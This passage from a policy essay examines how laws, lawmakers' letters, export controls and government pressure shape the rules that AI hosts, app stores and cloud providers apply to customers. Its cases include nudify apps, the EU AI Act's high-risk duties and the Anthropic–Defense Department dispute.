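The AI Act also divides duties between companies when a product is "high-risk", a category that includes many systems for credit, hiring and education. If a bank adapts a general model to decide who gets a loan, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the main legal duties.

The bank can't meet all of these requirements alone, because it didn't train the model. Article 25 therefore requires the bank and its suppliers, including any API provider, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs. The agreement could also settle who monitors what, which hosts' ordinary terms often leave unclear. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

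A host's own rules can change its legal duties. If a company offers an AI system and clearly specifies that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one, it has no duty to cooperate with a customer who does so or to hand over documentation. This is fair to a company whose customer has ignored its instructions, but it also lets cautious companies forbid a use in their terms, make little effort to detect it, and owe less help to customers who do it anyway.

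These rules will not help anyone soon, because the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements until December 2027 for uses such as lending and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

### Letters from politicians

American lawmakers have mostly tried to influence hosts by asking them questions in public. After AI Forensics published its audit of Hugging Face, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how it reviews a Space before it goes public and how many Spaces it has found that can make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In the same letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, she asked which safety tasks belong to Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside supplier.

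In April, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple to ask how many employees look for nudify apps, how many reports users had sent in the past year, and how many such apps Apple had found by itself (Ossoff, 2026). Apple's transparency report includes none of these numbers. He also asked about nudify services that let users log in with an Apple account. Apple could withdraw its login system from a website it never approved for its store, so its influence extends beyond app review.

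Neither senator could force an answer alone. Hassan is the committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, and Ossoff presented his questions as research for possible legislation. A company can answer such letters privately or not at all. Three other senators received a reply to their letter about Grok, but Apple's account of its private negotiations with xAI became public only because someone leaked it.

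Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings about Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media and online services regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content, Loupia reports. The referral could lead to more than a letter. Arcom may matter most, because the Commission directly supervises only the very largest platforms and national regulators supervise the rest. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to Nvidia's announcement. That is far below the EU threshold for the largest platforms, although the law also counts visitors without accounts. Hugging Face was not among the recipients of the requests the Commission sent on 2 December.

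Informal pressure is quick, can expose facts that a company would prefer to keep private, and can serve almost any purpose. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US Justice Department demanded it, although no court had ruled the app illegal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A request from a senator with no power over Apple is clearly persuasion, but a demand from a department that can investigate a company or cancel its contracts may be coercion.

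### Using hosts to control other companies

Some laws impose duties on hosts so that governments can regulate the hosts' customers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier export controls restricted chip shipments to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries.

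To find out whether a licence is necessary, a data-centre operator has to know which of its customers are Chinese companies and how much computing they use. Its records show how much computing each customer uses, but identifying the Chinese companies is harder, because a Chinese developer could rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. The operator therefore needs to know who owns the customer and who will use the machines, as well as the name on the account.

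The rule resembles the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed, in which cloud providers verify customers on a government's behalf, but it targets a country's companies rather than a dangerous use. It may still have large effects. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in stressing the damage, but the estimate fits the earlier point that a cloud provider's refusal matters most for very large jobs.

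The US government has also influenced which models API providers can offer. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

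Those 19 days would have felt much like a suspension to a deployer. A company that had built its product on one of the withdrawn models needed a substitute at once, although it had broken no rule. It also had nobody obvious to appeal to, since Anthropic hadn't made the decision and the government didn't deal directly with the deployer.

There may be good reasons to examine a powerful model before thousands of deployers have access, and a government can weigh threats that a company doesn't know about. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to challenge decisions in court. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Deployers therefore can't predict which models might become unavailable, and outsiders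 can't judge whether the controls make anyone safer.

### When a government wants fewer limits

In early 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over the usage policy for Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

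The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued. Despite the conflict, Anthropic now reviews applications for its least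 restricted cybersecurity access together with the US government.

The department reasonably argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. A commander can't easily plan around software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that surveillance law doesn't yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data about a person. Its case is stronger on reliability, which a developer is well placed to judge, than on what surveillance law should allow.

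Neither argument justifies punishing a supplier for refusing a contract, since the department was able to buy from someone else. If hosts expect to lose unrelated business whenever they enforce a limit the government dislikes, they will write weaker limits, including for customers outside defence. OpenAI's quick agreement also shows that one host's refusal can achieve little when a competitor is ready to take its place.

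Microsoft had more leverage in its dispute with the Israeli military than Anthropic had in dealing with its own government. Microsoft could cut off a foreign ministry's subscriptions and keep most of its other business, while Anthropic's government could regulate it, buy from it and discourage others from buying.

### Do private rules fill gaps or delay the law?

Hosts' rules against undressing tools are older than the laws against them. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude in 2019, seven years before the EU's ban, and Google Play already had a rule against apps that claim to undress people when researchers tested its store. This supports the view that private rules fill gaps in the law until legislators act.

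Most of the face-swap apps in Daffalla and colleagues' audit had no working safeguard, although both stores banned the images the apps could make. For much of this period, the stores' rules filled the gap in writing but not in practice. But the rules gave journalists and watchdogs a standard to hold the companies to, and many apps disappeared as a result.

Private rules still matter after a law passes. An app store can forbid fake bikini pictures, which the EU ban doesn't cover, and it can apply its rule in countries that have no such law. Microsoft's ban on facial recognition for American police restricts a technology that many departments could otherwise buy legally. In these cases the host has chosen a stricter rule than the law, and legislatures may never adopt it.

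The opposite claim is that private rules delay the law, because companies can point to their policies and ask politicians to leave the matter to them. The Commission's first proposal fits this account, since it left out undressing tools when the large hosts already had rules against such abuse. But the omission could just as easily reflect other priorities, because the main purpose of the amendments was to simplify the AI Act.

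The Grok case suggests that a visible failure can end such a delay quickly. Abuse involving Grok became a scandal around the turn of the year, the EU had a final text by July, and the ban applied by December. X had content rules throughout, but lawmakers evidently weren't willing to wait once millions of people could see that the rules weren't working. A less visible failure might have left the proposal unchanged, since failures involving small nudify apps had drawn little attention for years.

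Platforms sometimes change their rules after a new law passes. Civitai cited the AI Act and the Take It Down Act when it banned models of real people in 2025. Apple clarified its rule on non-consensual images in October 2026, after the EU had published its ban and about seven weeks before the ban applied. Apple also acted three days after a watchdog's enquiry, so we can't tell from the timing whether the ban or the enquiry mattered more.

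Under the EU's test of adequate safeguards, the law and the platforms influence each other. Regulators will compare a developer's measures with the state of the art, which depends largely on what companies such as OpenAI and Google have shown to be possible. If a few hosts build better filters, the legal standard rises for everyone who offers a similar tool. A host that wants to avoid the expense of better filters therefore has some reason to hope its competitors don't build them.

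Shultz and colleagues want the law to require more of the work that hosts now do voluntarily. They propose requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, with liability modelled on Britain's "failure to prevent" offences. Under the British bribery law, a company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under a similar rule, a cloud provider could be punished for ignoring obvious signs that a customer runs a nudify site, but it would not have to catch every such site.

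This would raise *L*, the expected liability, which rarely gives hosts a reason to act, and it would reach the suppliers that offshore sites depend on. It would also make hosts more likely to block legitimate apps by mistake. Alexandersson warns that companies facing enormous fines will block too much, and a small developer whose legitimate photo editor is removed has far less power to resist than xAI did. A duty to prevent abuse would therefore need to come with a duty to give reasons and hear appeals. The DSA already imposes that second duty on many hosts in Europe, but American law generally does not.
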